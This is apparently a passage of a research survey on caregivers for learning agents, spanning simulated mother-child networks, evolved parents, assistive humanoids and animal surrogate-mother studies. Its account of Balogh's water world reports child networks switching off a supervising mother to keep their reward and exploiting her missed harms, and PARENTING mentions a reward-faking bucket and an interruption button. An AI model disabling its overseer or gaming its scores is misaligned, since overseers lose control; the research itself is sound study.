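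Suppose a parent says "It is a duck". If the child had said "He is a turtle", all three pairs would match and the score would be 1. If the child had said "He a turtle", only the article and noun would match, for a score of 1/3. Parents mostly speak grammatically, so they will repeat grammatical patterns more often than ungrammatical ones, even if they don't intend to teach. The measure is narrow, however. Liu and colleagues illustrate alignment with a child who says "I eat" and a parent who replies "Mommy eats too", but that reply would score 0 because "I" is a pronoun and "Mommy" is a noun.

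Semantic contingency may have done harm because parents often repeat a child's faulty sentence in corrected form. If the child says "He a lion" and the parent answers "Yes, he's a lion", the two sentences are very close in meaning, so the error earns a high reward. Affective feedback led to longer utterances, which leave more room for mistakes, but the estimates in the table already control for length. Liu and colleagues suggest that both kinds of feedback may help with something other than grammar. Semantic contingency, for example, led to a more varied vocabulary than the other kinds did.

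None of the four rewards reliably improved performance on tests of whether a model assigns a higher probability to a correct sentence than to a slightly altered, incorrect one. A reward aimed directly at grammatical errors did improve it, but its reward model was trained on sentences from the same tests. The parents' replies thus changed what the models tended to produce, but it is unclear whether the models learned any general rule from them. The tests also overlap only partly with the mistakes children make. What learners say matters in its own right because, as Fourtassi (2026) notes in seminar slides, children use what they know to communicate as well as absorbing what they hear.

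### A mother network that stops and replaces

Since August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has proposed giving AI "maternal instincts", so that a machine more capable than people would look after them as a mother looks after her child. Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, argues that such a machine would first have to be a child itself and learn from someone how to care. Balogh therefore simulated a "mother" network that raises a "child" network. The mother supervises how the child treats other people, but doesn't comfort or feed the child.

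The simulated people occasionally ask for water, and the child has two steps to respond before it counts as a lapse. The child can hand over the water, swap it in case it is poisoned, as it sometimes is, do its own task for a reward r, or do a faster version for r + 1. Bringing clean water to the person who asked earns 3 points of thanks.

The mother learns to score every action by the harm that it makes unavoidable:

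score = 1 − the lowest level of harm the child can still guarantee after the action

A lapse has a harm level of 0.8 and a poisoning has a level of 1. Suppose the water is poisoned and two steps remain. If the child does its own task, nobody suffers immediately, but in the next step the child can only poison the person or let the deadline pass. Doing its own task therefore scores 0.2. Swapping the water scores 1, because the child can serve clean water in the remaining step.

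When the child proposes something harmful, the mother ends that attempt without a reward and takes a correct action instead. Her action protects the thirsty person, and the lost reward teaches the child. Correction alone would not teach it, as can be seen from the payoffs for a child whose own task is worth 4 points. These payoffs exclude rewards from later steps.

| What happens to a request | The child's reward |
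| --- | --- |
| The child serves it | 3 |
| The child does its own task, the mother serves, and the child also gets the thanks | 7 |
| The child does its own task, the mother serves, and the child gets no thanks | 4 |
| The mother stops the child and serves | 0 |

With this method, the child learned to serve requests after very few mistakes. A child that the mother merely corrected did not learn.

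The child must also be able to use the mother's judgements after the mother leaves, so it trains its own scoring network to reproduce them. A fixed rule then limits the child to actions that score at least 0.5 or, if there are none, to those with the highest score. The child chooses among these according to its own reward.

Balogh built this rule in, and much of the result depends on it. In one experiment without it, three of five children still poisoned people even though their scores were correct, because habits from earlier training persisted. The mother passes on a set of judgements, and the designer makes sure that the child obeys them.

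### What the mother had not seen

The mother had to learn how to judge. Balogh at first weighted the mother's training by how often the child currently took each action. The mother's error was then about one in a million on the child's current behaviour, but 13 to 27 percent over all combinations of situation and action.

Two ways of averaging the same mistakes account for the gap:

visible error = sum over all cases of (how often the child does it × the mother's error on it)

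full error = plain average of the mother's error over all cases

Suppose a world has 100 possible cases and the child currently produces only 80 of them. A mother that judged those 80 perfectly and the other 20 completely wrongly would have an error of zero on the cases the child produces and 20 percent across all cases. More training of the same kind would not help, because the 20 missing cases add nothing to the error that training reduces.

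A child that is still learning will eventually try something else. The method of stopping probably makes this worse, because a child that quickly gives up harmful proposals leaves the mother with few examples of them. The child also learns the mother's judgements in the situations it meets, so it could inherit her gaps and discover them only after she has gone.

Balogh fixed the discrepancy by having the mother also judge actions that the child had not chosen. In a stricter version of the experiment, the mother learned every case to within 0.04 of the correct score, and five children each learned to match the mother to within 0.04. A child's score could therefore be off by at most 0.08. Errors below 0.1 cannot put a poisoning, which scores 0, above a lapse, which scores 0.2. Balogh checked 156 saved versions of the networks on every case and found no route to a poisoning.

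The four-person water world has only 238 combinations of situation and action, few enough to list. Nobody could list everything that an infant with 53 motors might do, and the caregiver would have to predict the result of an action the infant didn't take in order to judge it. The blind spot is a form of overfitting to a training partner, and researchers who tested a trained caregiver only with the infant it trained with would measure only the visible error. They could get closer to the full error by also testing it with infants of other temperaments, or by making the infant occasionally act at random.

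### What the child takes over from its mother

Balogh also gave a mother a rule that was too cautious in one place and missed a harm in another. A child whose scores were frozen after its upbringing kept both faults, while one that went on learning from what happened to the recipients corrected both. When the child's own reward could also influence the scores, it corrected the excess caution but exploited the missed harm in four out of five runs.

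Balogh mentions a less visible way that a caregiver's peculiarity might pass to an infant agent. Other researchers found that a language model picked up a trait of another model by training on its output, even when that output was only number sequences. This happened when the two shared a base model or closely matched in behaviour. The same effect might occur between a trained caregiver and an infant agent built from the same network, but this was not tested in the water world.

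The child also had to care for people it had not met. An early version that had learned the names of two people, Anna and Béla, failed with a newcomer in a quarter to a third of cases. Balogh then described situations by 27 roles instead of names, such as giving clean water to the person who asked. Scores learned with two people could then be used unchanged with 128. An infant agent that saw its caregivers this way could not tell them apart, so it could never become attached to one of them.

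In the main test of whether the lessons last, Balogh removed the mother, added two new people and raised the reward for the child's own task from 2 to 60. The child's scores then did not permit any action that caused avoidable harm in any of five runs. The results of an earlier test had not met criteria fixed in advance. Balogh attributes this partly to two badly chosen criteria, but one of the five children also kept causing avoidable lapses because its scores did not account for what would happen a step later.

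Stopping the child has another drawback, because the rule that protects other people does not protect the mother. In one simulation, the child could switch the mother off and then earn its own reward without interruption. Doing so earns the child more when the reward for thanks is less than about 0.82 times the reward for its own task. If thanks are worth 3, the task must be worth more than about 3.7. With a task worth 6, children often switched off a mother that stopped them, and this happened in every run. They almost never switched off a mother that only corrected them, since it was doing their work for them.

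### Parents that evolved to feed their young

Evolution can produce a caregiver without anyone defining good care. In *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution*, Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues (2024) started with 2,000 agents with random neural networks on a 100-by-100 grid where plants grow. Each agent is born with 65 units of energy and dies when they run out. It loses 0.1 units per step plus 1 for every action, and gains 20 by eating a plant. An agent with at least 85 units can spend 30 to produce an offspring, which inherits its network with small random changes. An agent can also give 20 units of its own energy to another agent directly in front of it.

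For its first 100 steps, an agent is an infant and cannot reproduce. If it acted at every step without eating, its energy would last for 59 steps, so it needs three plants to reach adulthood, or five if infants get only half the energy from a plant. Feeding an infant costs the parent energy and brings it nothing in return. Biologists explain such behaviour by Hamilton's rule, which says that a gene for helping relatives spreads when

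relatedness × benefit to the recipient > cost to the helper

Here relatedness is close to 1, because an offspring is almost a copy of its only parent. The researchers made life harder for infants by reducing the energy they gained from food, or by making their attempts to eat or to move fail more often. Each setting had 20 runs of 500,000 steps. Agents fed others more often and favoured their own offspring more strongly where being fed was associated with a larger gain in lifespan. The size of this gain accounted for about 25 percent of the variation in the amount of feeding, measured on a logarithmic scale, and about 12 percent of the variation in favouritism.

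The estimate of the benefit is probably too high because it compares the lifespans of agents that did and did not receive food as infants, and an infant that dies almost at once has little time to be fed. Still, the agents fed their own offspring more often than they would have if they had fed whichever agent happened to be in front of them.

The researchers also removed the signal that tells an agent which others are its offspring and, in separate runs, placed newborns at random instead of next to their parents. Both changes weakened the link between the benefit of being fed and the amount of feeding that evolved, but random placement weakened it more. Much of the apparent care for offspring therefore depended on their being nearby.

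These parents had no training goal. Their feeding evolved because families that fed their young were more likely to survive in a harsh world. An agent's network does not change during its lifetime, so feeding is a fixed reflex. A parent cannot learn what its own infant needs, nor can the infant learn what to expect from it.

### A supporter that shares the reward

Shibata, Yamazaki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Assist*, trained two simulated humanoids together. One, the recipient, has weakened joints and cannot get up by itself. The other, the supporter, learns to help it, with this reward:

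supporter's reward = ½ × its own score + ½ × the recipient's score

Both scores depend mainly on how natural the movement is and how closely it follows recordings of real people, such as one person helping another up from the floor or out of bed. They also rise with the height of the recipient's head. The supporter is therefore optimised for both imitation and the recipient's success. Shibata and colleagues report no comparison without the head-height term, so their results don't show how much it contributed.

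The results show why the recipient has to take part. When the researchers replayed the recipient's movements from a recording, it stood up whether or not anyone helped, so the supporter could learn nothing about support. A recipient that had learned beforehand and then stopped learning worked better. In that case, 62 percent of attempts to help it up succeeded, meaning that both bodies stayed within half a metre of the recorded movements. When both learned together, 75 percent succeeded, or 83 percent without a feature that moved the supporter's target positions along with the recipient's body.

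Another comparison shows a possible effect of training a caregiver with only one kind of partner. The supporter normally earns reward for firm hand contact when it is near the recipient. The researchers also trained a version that only copied the recorded hand movements, and tested both on scenes of care on a bed.

| Recipient | Reward for contact | Copying hand movements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As in training | 86% | 98% |
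| 1.5 times as heavy | 68% | 56% |
| Half the hip strength | 73% | 28% |

The imitator did best with the recipient it knew and much worse with a weaker one, so a researcher who tested only the familiar recipient would have chosen the wrong caregiver.

Giving the caregiver a share of the infant's reward might work better than the simpler scheme of giving it a point whenever the infant's distress ends. With points, the caregiver could earn more by letting the infant become distressed more often. If it instead received half of the infant's gains and losses, each step of distress would lower the caregiver's reward too. Nobody has tested this with the humanoids, whose recipient is a weak adult body with no distress to relieve.

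### Outgrowing a parent's habit

In *PARENTING*, Frye and Feige (2019) reversed the arrangement and trained only the learner. Their parent is a program that compares the learner's past or possible next actions and outputs a preference between them. In one experiment, the learner waters plants in a small garden, where each plant has a 5 percent chance of drying out at every step. The parent's own policy, walking clockwise round the edge, waters about two plants in ten steps.

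The learner shows the parent two short clips that start from the same situation with different actions. One begins with the action that it currently rates highest, and the other with a different action. The parent thus also judges things that the learner would usually not do, much as Balogh's mother eventually did. For a clip of T steps, the parent adds up

r₀ + r₁ + … + r_(T−1) + V(s_T)

where each r is 1 for watering a plant and 0 otherwise, and V(s_T) is what the parent would expect to earn by following its own habit after the clip ends. Later rewards count for less, by a factor of 0.9 per step.

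Suppose one dry plant is three steps away clockwise, a second is two steps away anticlockwise, and no others dry out. The parent would judge the two directions as follows.

| Length of clip | Sets off clockwise | Sets off anticlockwise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One step | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Two steps | 0.81 | 1.43 |

In a one-step clip, the learner goes anticlockwise and waters nothing. The parent assumes that the learner will then turn round and walk clockwise, as the parent would, so the step seems to waste time. A two-step clip shows the learner reaching the nearer plant, and the parent still expects the learner to water the other one later. The parent therefore prefers anticlockwise, even though it would never have gone that way itself.

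The order of training makes this possible. The learner first masters one-step clips, from which it learns to step anticlockwise when a dry plant is right next to it. In two-step clips, it tries out different first steps but always finishes with the best move it learned from one-step clips. The parent can therefore see what a good first step leads to. Frye and Feige prove that, if the parent's judgements are perfect, lengthening the clips in this way amounts to value iteration, a standard method for finding the best policy:

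V_T(s) = the highest value of r + V_(T−1)(s′) over all actions

Here s′ is the situation that follows the action, and V₀ is the value of the parent's habit. The formula omits the discount. Each extra step replaces one more habitual action with the best available one.

The learner received 1,000 comparisons at each clip length from one to four steps. By the end it watered plants nearly as well as possible and far outperformed its parent. For comparison, an ordinary reinforcement learner watered more than five plants in ten steps.

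The learner was eventually no longer limited to the parent's way of walking, but it kept the parent's idea of what counts as watering. The garden contains a bucket that makes every plant look watered to anyone who steps in it, and the parent never preferred a clip in which the learner stepped in the bucket. A parent with a mistaken idea of success would presumably have passed on that mistake, however long the clips became. This parent also calculated every value exactly, which no person could do.

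Frye and Feige's learner had no reward of its own to protect, unlike Balogh's child. In another test, it could press a button to remove the risk of being interrupted on the way to a goal. After 50 comparisons, it had not learned to press the button in any of 100 trials. An infant agent with hunger or distress would have more to lose from interruptions, so it may be more like Balogh's child.

### No test of attachment so far

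None of these studies measured an infant agent's attachment to the trained caregiver that raised it. Liu and colleagues' language models receive a score without interacting with a caregiver, and Balogh tested how the child treated other people, not whether it sought out its mother. The humanoid recipient gets help from only one supporter and cannot choose another.

The evolved parents come closest, since their infants can depend on them for food. But an infant sees only which agents are infants and which are its own offspring. It has no signal identifying its parent, and its network cannot learn one. Taylor-Davies and colleagues measured whom the parents fed, so their results are evidence about the parents' care but not about the infants' attachment.

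As a small first test, researchers could train several pairs of infants and caregivers in the ten-cell world of Zhou and colleagues, using a different random seed for each pair. Each caregiver would share its infant's reward and have an appearance that the infant can recognise. The researchers could then offer a distressed infant a choice between its own caregiver at one end of the row and another infant's caregiver at the other.

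## Animals and human infants given artificial caregivers

In the 1950s, the psychologist Harry Harlow housed newborn monkeys with two artificial mothers each and let them go to either. Nobody has yet offered this choice to an infant agent with a trained caregiver. Since then, researchers have also given artificial caregivers to birds and, for a few minutes at a time, to human babies. These experiments are the best available evidence on whether a caregiver's peculiarities have lasting effects, although living infants are born with needs that a simulated one may lack.

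### Cloth and wire

*The Nature of Love* (Harlow, 1958) describes two artificial mothers. One was a block of wood covered in sponge rubber and terry cloth, with a light bulb behind it for warmth. The other was a wire-mesh frame that was just as warm and supported an infant equally well. Eight newborn macaques had both mothers next to their cages. Four got all their milk from the cloth mother, and the other four from the wire mother.

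The infants that drank from the wire mother spent less time on her as they got older and more on the cloth mother, who never fed them. This was evidence against the view, held by most psychologists at the time, that babies come to love their mothers because mothers bring food. The preference for cloth lasted throughout 165 days of testing. When a moving toy bear frightened the infants, both groups ran to the cloth mother.

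Harlow also put four of the eight infants in an unfamiliar room twice a week for eight weeks. When the cloth mother was there, the infants clutched it at first, but after a few sessions they began to use it as a secure base, exploring the room and returning to it. When it was absent, they often froze, cried or ran about screaming, and their scores for emotional behaviour were twice as high. The wire mother's presence did not calm them.

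Harlow's cloth mother never moved, so none of its behaviour depended on what the infant did. But the infant's own act of clinging always brought comfort. The cloth mother resembled the comforting caregiver of Zhou and colleagues in this respect. Harlow's result is therefore not evidence that infants can do without contingency.

Four other infants grew up with no artificial mother until they were 250 days old. When they were then given cloth and wire mothers, they screamed and kept as far away as they could for 12 to 48 hours. Within ten days they were spending about nine hours a day on the cloth mother, half as long as infants raised with it from birth. After about two months, having the cloth mother in the unfamiliar room halved their distress too, though they approached it hesitantly.

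In 1958 Harlow had no doubt that these four infants had come to love the cloth mother, though less intensely. But in *Love in Infant Monkeys* (Harlow, 1959), he wrote that the early deprivation had evidently left them unable to form a lasting tie. Four monkeys are too few to settle the question, especially since they were about three months older than the comparison group had been at the same stage.

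### A mother that moves

William Mason and Gershon Berkson compared monkeys whose artificial mothers moved with monkeys whose artificial mothers stayed still. According to the review *Recommendations for Abnormal Behaviour Ethograms in Monkey Research*, only the monkeys with stationary mothers began rocking their bodies, as some children raised in institutions also do. Monkeys in both groups clasped or sucked their own bodies. The review suggests that infants rock when they get too little movement and too few of the muscle and joint sensations that come with it.

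Recorded care could supply movement like this, since MIMo's mother sways as she holds the infant. But MIMo has no need for movement, so it would not start rocking if she kept still. A designer who wanted to study this kind of deprivation would first have to give MIMo a need for movement.

The benefits of a moving mother also had limits. Anderson, McKenney and Mason (1977), in *Effects of maternal mobility, partner, and endocrine state on social responsiveness*, studied rhesus monkeys aged four to five that had spent their first year with a moving or a stationary cloth mother. At first, the males from the moving-mother group generally avoided social interaction.

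*Contrasts in visual responsiveness and emotional arousal between rhesus monkeys* (Wood, Mason and Kenney, 1979) compared monkeys raised with dogs as substitute mothers and monkeys raised with inanimate ones, all in outdoor cages with plenty to look at. Between 18 and 30 months of age, the dog-raised monkeys looked at coloured slides more often and for longer, and responded more to novelty and complexity. A dog moves, plays and reacts to what a monkey does, so it is unclear which of these made the difference.

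Brunelli, Blake and colleagues, in *Effects of a Mechanical Response-Contingent Surrogate on the Development of Behaviors*, tried to isolate the effect of a surrogate's responsiveness. Macaques raised with only other infants tend to cling to each other for long periods, which keeps them from exploring. The researchers housed 12 infants in pairs, giving six a mechanical surrogate that responded to them and the other six an identical surrogate that did not. After comparing the groups, they pooled all 12 animals for further analysis. This suggests that responsiveness made little difference, but with six monkeys per group, they could have detected only a large effect. Every infant also had a live partner that reacted to it all day, which may have masked any benefit from a responsive surrogate.

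### Robot mothers for quail

The chicks of ducks, geese, hens and quail imprint during a short period after hatching, forming a lasting attachment to something they see and follow, normally their mother. Konrad Lorenz became famous for the goslings that followed him. Horizons' *Only connect* (2019) describes chicks that treat a mobile robot as their mother.

A French team used this tendency to test what chicks learn from a mother that moves. In *Influence of a mobile robot on the spatial behaviour of quail chicks*, some chicks grew up with a moving robot that carried a heater, which encouraged them to follow it, and others grew up with a stationary heater. The chicks raised with the robot later did better in tests of exploring and of finding a way round an obstacle. Zyga (2011), in a news report on the study, describes the improvement as limited.

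A real hen has a similar effect. In *Effect of mothering on the spatial exploratory behavior of quail chicks*, chicks raised by a hen later spread out more in a new enclosure and found food more easily than chicks raised without one. These benefits may come largely from travelling, since a chick that follows anything around gets practice in finding its way. They are weak evidence of how the chicks felt about the robot.

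An individual hen's habits also affect the chicks she raises. *Age Affects the Expression of Maternal Care and Subsequent Behavioural Development* compared chicks fostered by two-month-old hens with chicks fostered by eight-month-old hens. None of the hens had raised chicks before. The older hens warmed the chicks for longer and rejected them less, and the two groups of chicks came to differ in fearfulness and sociability. The chicks were not the hens' own, so they could not have inherited these differences from the hens.

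But the same hen can affect different chicks differently. *Development of Fearfulness in Birds* reports an experiment with two lines of quail, one bred to freeze briefly when frightened and the other to freeze for a long time. Hens from both lines fostered chicks, and the chicks' own genes altered the hens' influence on them. In the model by Zhou and colleagues, the infant's ability to calm itself similarly alters the caregiver's influence.

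### Smiles on cue and a talking car

Human babies provide the clearest evidence about contingency, because Michael Goldstein, Andrew King and Meredith West tested them with a yoked control. *How Much of Language Acquisition Does Operant Conditioning Explain?* (Sturdy and Nicoladis, 2017) describes the design. After half an hour to get used to the room, each eight-month-old went through three ten-minute periods. In the first, mother and baby played as usual. In the second, mothers in one group smiled and moved closer whenever the baby made a sound, while mothers in the yoked group did the same things at times unrelated to the baby's sounds. In the third, the mothers stopped giving these responses. Each group had 15 mothers, according to a 2003 report by KSL, an American broadcaster.

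Only the babies whose mothers smiled in response to their sounds began to babble more and in a more mature way, and the change continued after the smiling stopped. The mothers did not speak when they responded, so the babies cannot have been copying their speech.

Sturdy and Nicoladis see this as ordinary operant conditioning, in which an act becomes more frequent because a reward follows it. A reinforcement learner could do the same if its designer made smiles rewarding. Babies can also pick up the kind of sound a caregiver answers with, as *Social feedback to infants' babbling facilitates rapid phonological learning* (2008) reports from an experiment with drawn-out vowels and syllables. If a scripted caregiver always answered with the same kind of sound, its infant might therefore make mostly that kind of sound.

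Even an object that does not look alive can act as a caregiver. *Timely responses—even from a car—drive babies' learning* (Dean, 2024) describes an experiment in which Julia Venditti, Goldstein and their colleagues put more than 60 babies aged seven to eight months in a playroom with a parent and either a stranger or a remote-controlled car. When a baby in the contingent groups babbled, the car rolled forward and played a vowel sound, or the stranger made a similar sound, smiled and touched the baby's shoulder. Both responded as often as the baby's own caregiver would. In the yoked groups, the same responses came at random times.

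After ten minutes, the car or stranger stopped responding for two minutes. Babies in all four groups became more vocal, but the increase was largest in those with the contingent car. They grabbed the car, moved it, babbled at it and paid attention mainly to it, while babies in the other groups looked more to their caregivers. Psychologists call such an increase in behavior an extinction burst. It suggests that the babies had learned to expect a response and were trying to get it back.

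The stronger reaction to the car than to the stranger is harder to interpret. Babies of this age have met many people who talk to them for a while and then stop, but had never had a car fall silent. The car is also a toy that a baby can grab. The experiment didn't test whether the babies would go to the car for comfort, so it is evidence that they quickly learned an expectation, not that they became attached to the car.

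*Infant Vocal Behavior During Contingent Vocal Imitation and Its Interruption* (2026) reports no extinction burst after a period in which babies heard imitations of their own sounds. The researchers consider short exposure as one possible explanation. They say exposure lasted 20 minutes in the car study, compared with Dean's 10. They also note that adults were visible in earlier studies, which may have kept the babies engaged.

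Even younger babies respond socially to an object they can control. *Co-dependency of exchanged behaviors is a cue for agency attribution in 10-month-olds* recounts an experiment in which John Watson hung a toy above the cribs of two-month-olds and had it move when they moved their heads. The babies moved their heads more and began to smile and coo at the toy. Babies in a yoked group, whose toy moved regardless of what they did, did neither.

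### How much a parent's sensitivity explains

These experiments last minutes. The main evidence on how months of care affect human attachment is correlational. Nivison, Fearon and colleagues (2026), in *Annual Research Review*, combined earlier meta-analyses covering 253 studies and 37,444 participants and found a correlation of 0.25 between a caregiver's sensitivity and the child's attachment security. *Maternal and paternal sensitivity* (2024), one of those meta-analyses, had found the same overall correlation, with 0.26 for mothers and 0.21 for fathers.

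A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The square of 0.25 is 0.0625, so differences in measured sensitivity account for about 6 percent of the variation in measured security. Another way to picture it is to divide parents at the middle score for sensitivity and children at the middle score for security. If both scores follow a bell curve, the share of the more sensitive half whose children fall in the more secure half is

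1/2 + arcsin(0.25)/π ≈ 0.58

For the less sensitive half of parents, it is 42 percent. Guessing which half the child is in from the parent's sensitivity is therefore only slightly more accurate than a coin toss.

The true correlation between sensitivity and security is probably stronger, because both measurements are rough. Observers may watch a parent only briefly, and a child may have a bad day in the laboratory. The usual correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If both reliabilities were 0.6, a figure made up for illustration, the corrected correlation would be 0.25/0.6, or about 0.42. The 2024 meta-analysis fits this explanation, because for mothers it found larger correlations when observers watched for longer, when they agreed better with one another, and when sensitivity and attachment were measured closer together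 in time.

Nivison and colleagues point out that most studies measure sensitivity during play or feeding, and cite evidence that sensitivity in more stressful situations is a better guide to attachment. The difference between everyday bids and emergencies also mattered for Petters's simulated infants.

The link between mothers' sensitivity and ambivalent attachment is especially weak. In the 2024 meta-analysis, sensitivity had a correlation of −0.12 with ambivalent attachment, compared with −0.19 for disorganised and −0.24 for avoidant attachment. One possible reason is that an average score hides inconsistency. A mother who responds very well one hour and not at all the next might get the same score as one who is consistently mediocre, although attachment theory predicts that their children will develop different attachment patterns.

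These figures come from observing families, so they don't prove that sensitivity causes security. The same genes could make a parent sensitive and a child easy to soothe. Nivison and colleagues cite studies suggesting that the family environment strongly influences attachment in early childhood, which makes a purely genetic explanation unlikely. But that environment includes money, noise, siblings and a second parent as well as the caregiver's sensitivity. A simulation in which the caregiver's type almost fully determines the infant's attachment pattern leaves out most of what makes children differ.

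### Fish raised among one colour

Some researchers raise animals and artificial learners in the same way and compare the results. McGraw, Lee and Wood (2023), in *Parallel development of social preferences in fish and machines*, used artificial fish to recreate a 2004 experiment by Engeszer and colleagues. In the original experiment, young zebrafish lived for several months with companions of one of two pigment types and later preferred the familiar type, whatever their own colour. The artificial fish lived with groupmates, not caregivers, in virtual tanks that resembled the originals.

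Four orange and four blue artificial fish grew up in separate groups. Each saw a small image from a camera on its head, and could swim forward and turn. Its only reward was for curiosity, a form of the surprise reward that Doyle and colleagues also tested. An extra neural network, trained to identify the fish's movements, directed this curiosity towards things the fish could affect.

After a million steps, McGraw and colleagues switched off the learning and the reward. They then placed each fish between an orange shoal and a blue one 1,000 times. On average, the fish spent 85.9 percent of the time with the familiar colour. Five spent more than 90 percent of their time there, and the other three spent between 55 and 63 percent. The average of these figures can be at most about 85 percent, so one of the numbers must be slightly wrong, though not by enough to matter. When all eight fish shared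 a tank, each stayed closer to fish of its own colour.

McGraw and colleagues explain that curiosity led the fish to prefer familiar companions because, during rearing, those companions were the least predictable things in the tank, so the fish learned to approach them. Switching off learning preserved that habit. The researchers say that fish that kept learning would keep looking for new surprises and would probably not come to prefer their own group. A programmer chose when to stop the learning, whereas imprinting in animals has its own time limit.

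The two shoals in the test moved in the same way and differed only in colour, so a fish may have learned to approach orange things and nothing about companions. Researchers could check by offering it a choice between an orange ball and a blue fish. The companions, like the caregiver in Doyle's room, were interesting because they moved. The eight fish had identical learning rules, so the gap between 55 and 90 percent must come from their random starting connections and their different experiences. A researcher who raised a single infant agent could easily mistake this kind of chance variation for an effect of the caregiver.

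The nearest later work, *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023), compares chicks and machines raised in the same visual surroundings. Some of the machines imprinted, but unlike the chicks, many did not. Learning carried over to new views of the object in 87 percent of the chicks but only 5 percent of the machines. General curiosity can thus produce something like imprinting, but far less reliably than a chick's brain does.

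### Effects that outlast their usefulness

A learned strategy should fade once it is no longer rewarded, as long as the learner keeps learning. But if care has changed a drive, the effect should last even when the learner has nothing else to gain.

Sexual imprinting in birds comes closest to a changed drive. Klaus Immelmann had Bengalese finches raise male zebra finches. As adults, these males courted Bengalese females rather than their own kind. They kept this preference even after living and breeding with zebra finch females, whereas a learned strategy would have changed with that experience. Birds reared by hand can likewise imprint on people. Tex, a hand-reared whooping crane, ignored male cranes and courted people, and the biologist George Archibald had to dance with her for several springs to bring her into breeding condition. To prevent such imprinting, keepers who raise cranes and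 condors for release often feed the chicks with a puppet shaped like an adult bird's head.

The foster parent influenced whom these birds courted, but it did not create their urge to court. Similarly, a newly hatched chick will follow something in any case, and it learns what to follow through imprinting.

One of Harlow's monkeys preferred cloth mothers without faces. It was born a month early, before the team had designed a face for the cloth mother, so it spent 180 days with one whose head was a plain ball of wood. Harlow then gave it two cloth mothers with painted faces. The monkey turned each head around to show only the blank back, and did so again every time the experimenter turned the face forward. Later it pulled the heads off. It showed no fear, and a blank head brought no extra milk or comfort. Living with a faceless mother had apparently affected what it wanted in other mothers,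 but this was a single animal.

| Learner | Effect | Closest category |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Babies whose sounds brought smiles | More and better babbling | Learned strategy |
| Babies with the responsive car | A burst of babbling when it fell silent | Expectation about one object |
| Artificial fish | Approached the familiar colour | Learned strategy, kept by switching off learning |
| Quail that followed a robot | Better at finding their way | A skill, not a preference |
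| Monkeys with motionless mothers | Rocking | Unmet need for movement |
| Monkey with a blank-faced mother | Turned painted faces away | General expectation or changed drive |
| Finches raised by another species | Courted that species | Changed target of an innate drive |

The table has no well-established case of a general expectation. The best human example is still Johnson and colleagues' study with animated shapes, which was observational.

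*Effects of social deprivation on maternal behavior of rhesus monkeys* (Arling and Harlow, 1967) found that females raised without mothers or early contact with peers were markedly deficient in caring for their own young. They may have lacked practice, an expectation of how monkeys treat one another, or some part of the urge to care. Because they were deprived of both mothers and peers, the deficit cannot be attributed to the missing mother alone.

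### What evolution had already supplied

A serious objection to applying these findings to infant agents is that animals have built-in drives and biases, which we might call templates, that determine which features of a caregiver matter. A simulated infant has a template only if a designer builds it in or simulated evolution produces it. Harlow's monkeys clung to cloth because evolution had given them a need for soft contact. In the same experiment, a simulated infant whose only reward was food would instead have gone to the wire mother whenever she had the milk.

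Some templates persist despite contrary experience. *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024) reports that newborn chicks act as if hidden objects continue to exist, even when raised in a virtual world where they don't. The built-in bias seems to keep the chicks from learning about the unnatural events. An infant agent without such a bias would probably adapt to an unnatural world, so a caregiver's oddities could affect it more than they would affect an animal.

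Goldstein argues that human babies need much less built in. He thinks they start with a tendency to notice timing and learn the rest from how the people around them respond. The talking car partly supports him, since a faceless machine could hold babies' attention by answering them. But those babies had already spent seven months with people, so the experiment shows only that a face is unnecessary for this kind of learning at that age. Newborns may still have a special interest in faces. McGraw and colleagues similarly show that artificial fish can prefer familiar companions without an innate social mechanism, which leaves open whether real fish have one.

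The animals' evolved templates for a caregiver were also surprisingly loose. Monkeys accepted a block of wood wrapped in a towel, and quail accepted a heated robot. The looser the template, the more its details depend on the caregiver the infant actually has. This is why a goose could end up following Lorenz, and why an evolved template does not protect an infant from a peculiar caregiver.

Some effects in the table should therefore carry over to simulations more readily than others. Babbling for smiles needs only a reward and a caregiver whose response depends on what the infant does, so any reinforcement learner might do something similar. Rocking would require an agent with a need for movement. A preference like the finches' would require a drive whose target can be set by early experience and is hard to change later.

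Such a drive would be simple to build. Suppose that an infant agent stores a description m of its caregiver's appearance, and that v describes whoever it sees now:

reward for closeness = w × similarity(v, m)

m ← m + λ(v − m)

Here w sets the strength of the drive and λ sets how fast m changes. If λ is 0.1 during an early period, 20 sightings of the same caregiver move m about 88 percent of the way to that caregiver's appearance. The designer then sets λ to 0. Unlike the artificial fish, the infant could keep learning new behaviour, but it would still find its first caregiver's appearance the most rewarding.

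A researcher could raise two such infants, each with a caregiver of a different colour. After the early period ends, the researcher would offer each infant both caregivers, with the unfamiliar one giving better comfort. An infant without the special drive should switch once it has learned which caregiver helps more, while one with a strong enough drive would keep going back to the first.

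## How the kinds of caregiver compare on speed, cost and variety

In the systems compared below, researchers measured attachment only in simulated infants with scripted caregivers. Petters, Cittern and colleagues, and Zhou and colleagues all used this kind of caregiver.

| System | Who or what controls the caregiver | What the caregiver responds to | How soon | Infants raised | Attachment measured? |
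| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Petters's safe-range model | Script | The infant's signals | Promptly or slowly, depending on the run | Repeated runs | Yes, in a simulated Strange Situation |
| Ten-cell world of Zhou and colleagues | Script | Nothing, but comfort works only in cell 0 | Same step | 810 in two experiments | Yes, by distance from the caregiver |
| False invitations (Cittern and colleagues) | Script with fixed probabilities | Nothing | Same exchange | 100 runs per caregiver | Yes, by seeking and avoiding |
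| Two-ball room (Doyle and colleagues) | Script | Pointing, then gaze | After half a second of pointing | 15 in the first experiment | No |
| SEDRo nursery | Script and timetable | Crying, cooing, touching toys | As programmed | None | No |
| Nao at the table (Hiolle and colleagues) | Program, later the experimenter | Calls for comfort | One second for the program | One robot, 45 runs | No |
| iCub (Tanevska and colleagues) | 26 volunteers | Calls, and anything else they noticed | When they chose | One robot, 52 sessions | No |
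| Playhouse | People with written prompts | The room and the solver | Human speed | No infants | No |
| MIMo's mother | Recording of an actor | Nothing | Never | Two body sizes, no learning | No |
| Water world (Balogh) | Trained network | Harmful proposals | Before the harm occurs | Five per main test | No |
| Evolved parents (Taylor-Davies and colleagues) | Simulated evolution | Agents directly in front | Same step | Populations starting at 2,000 | No, only whom the parents fed |
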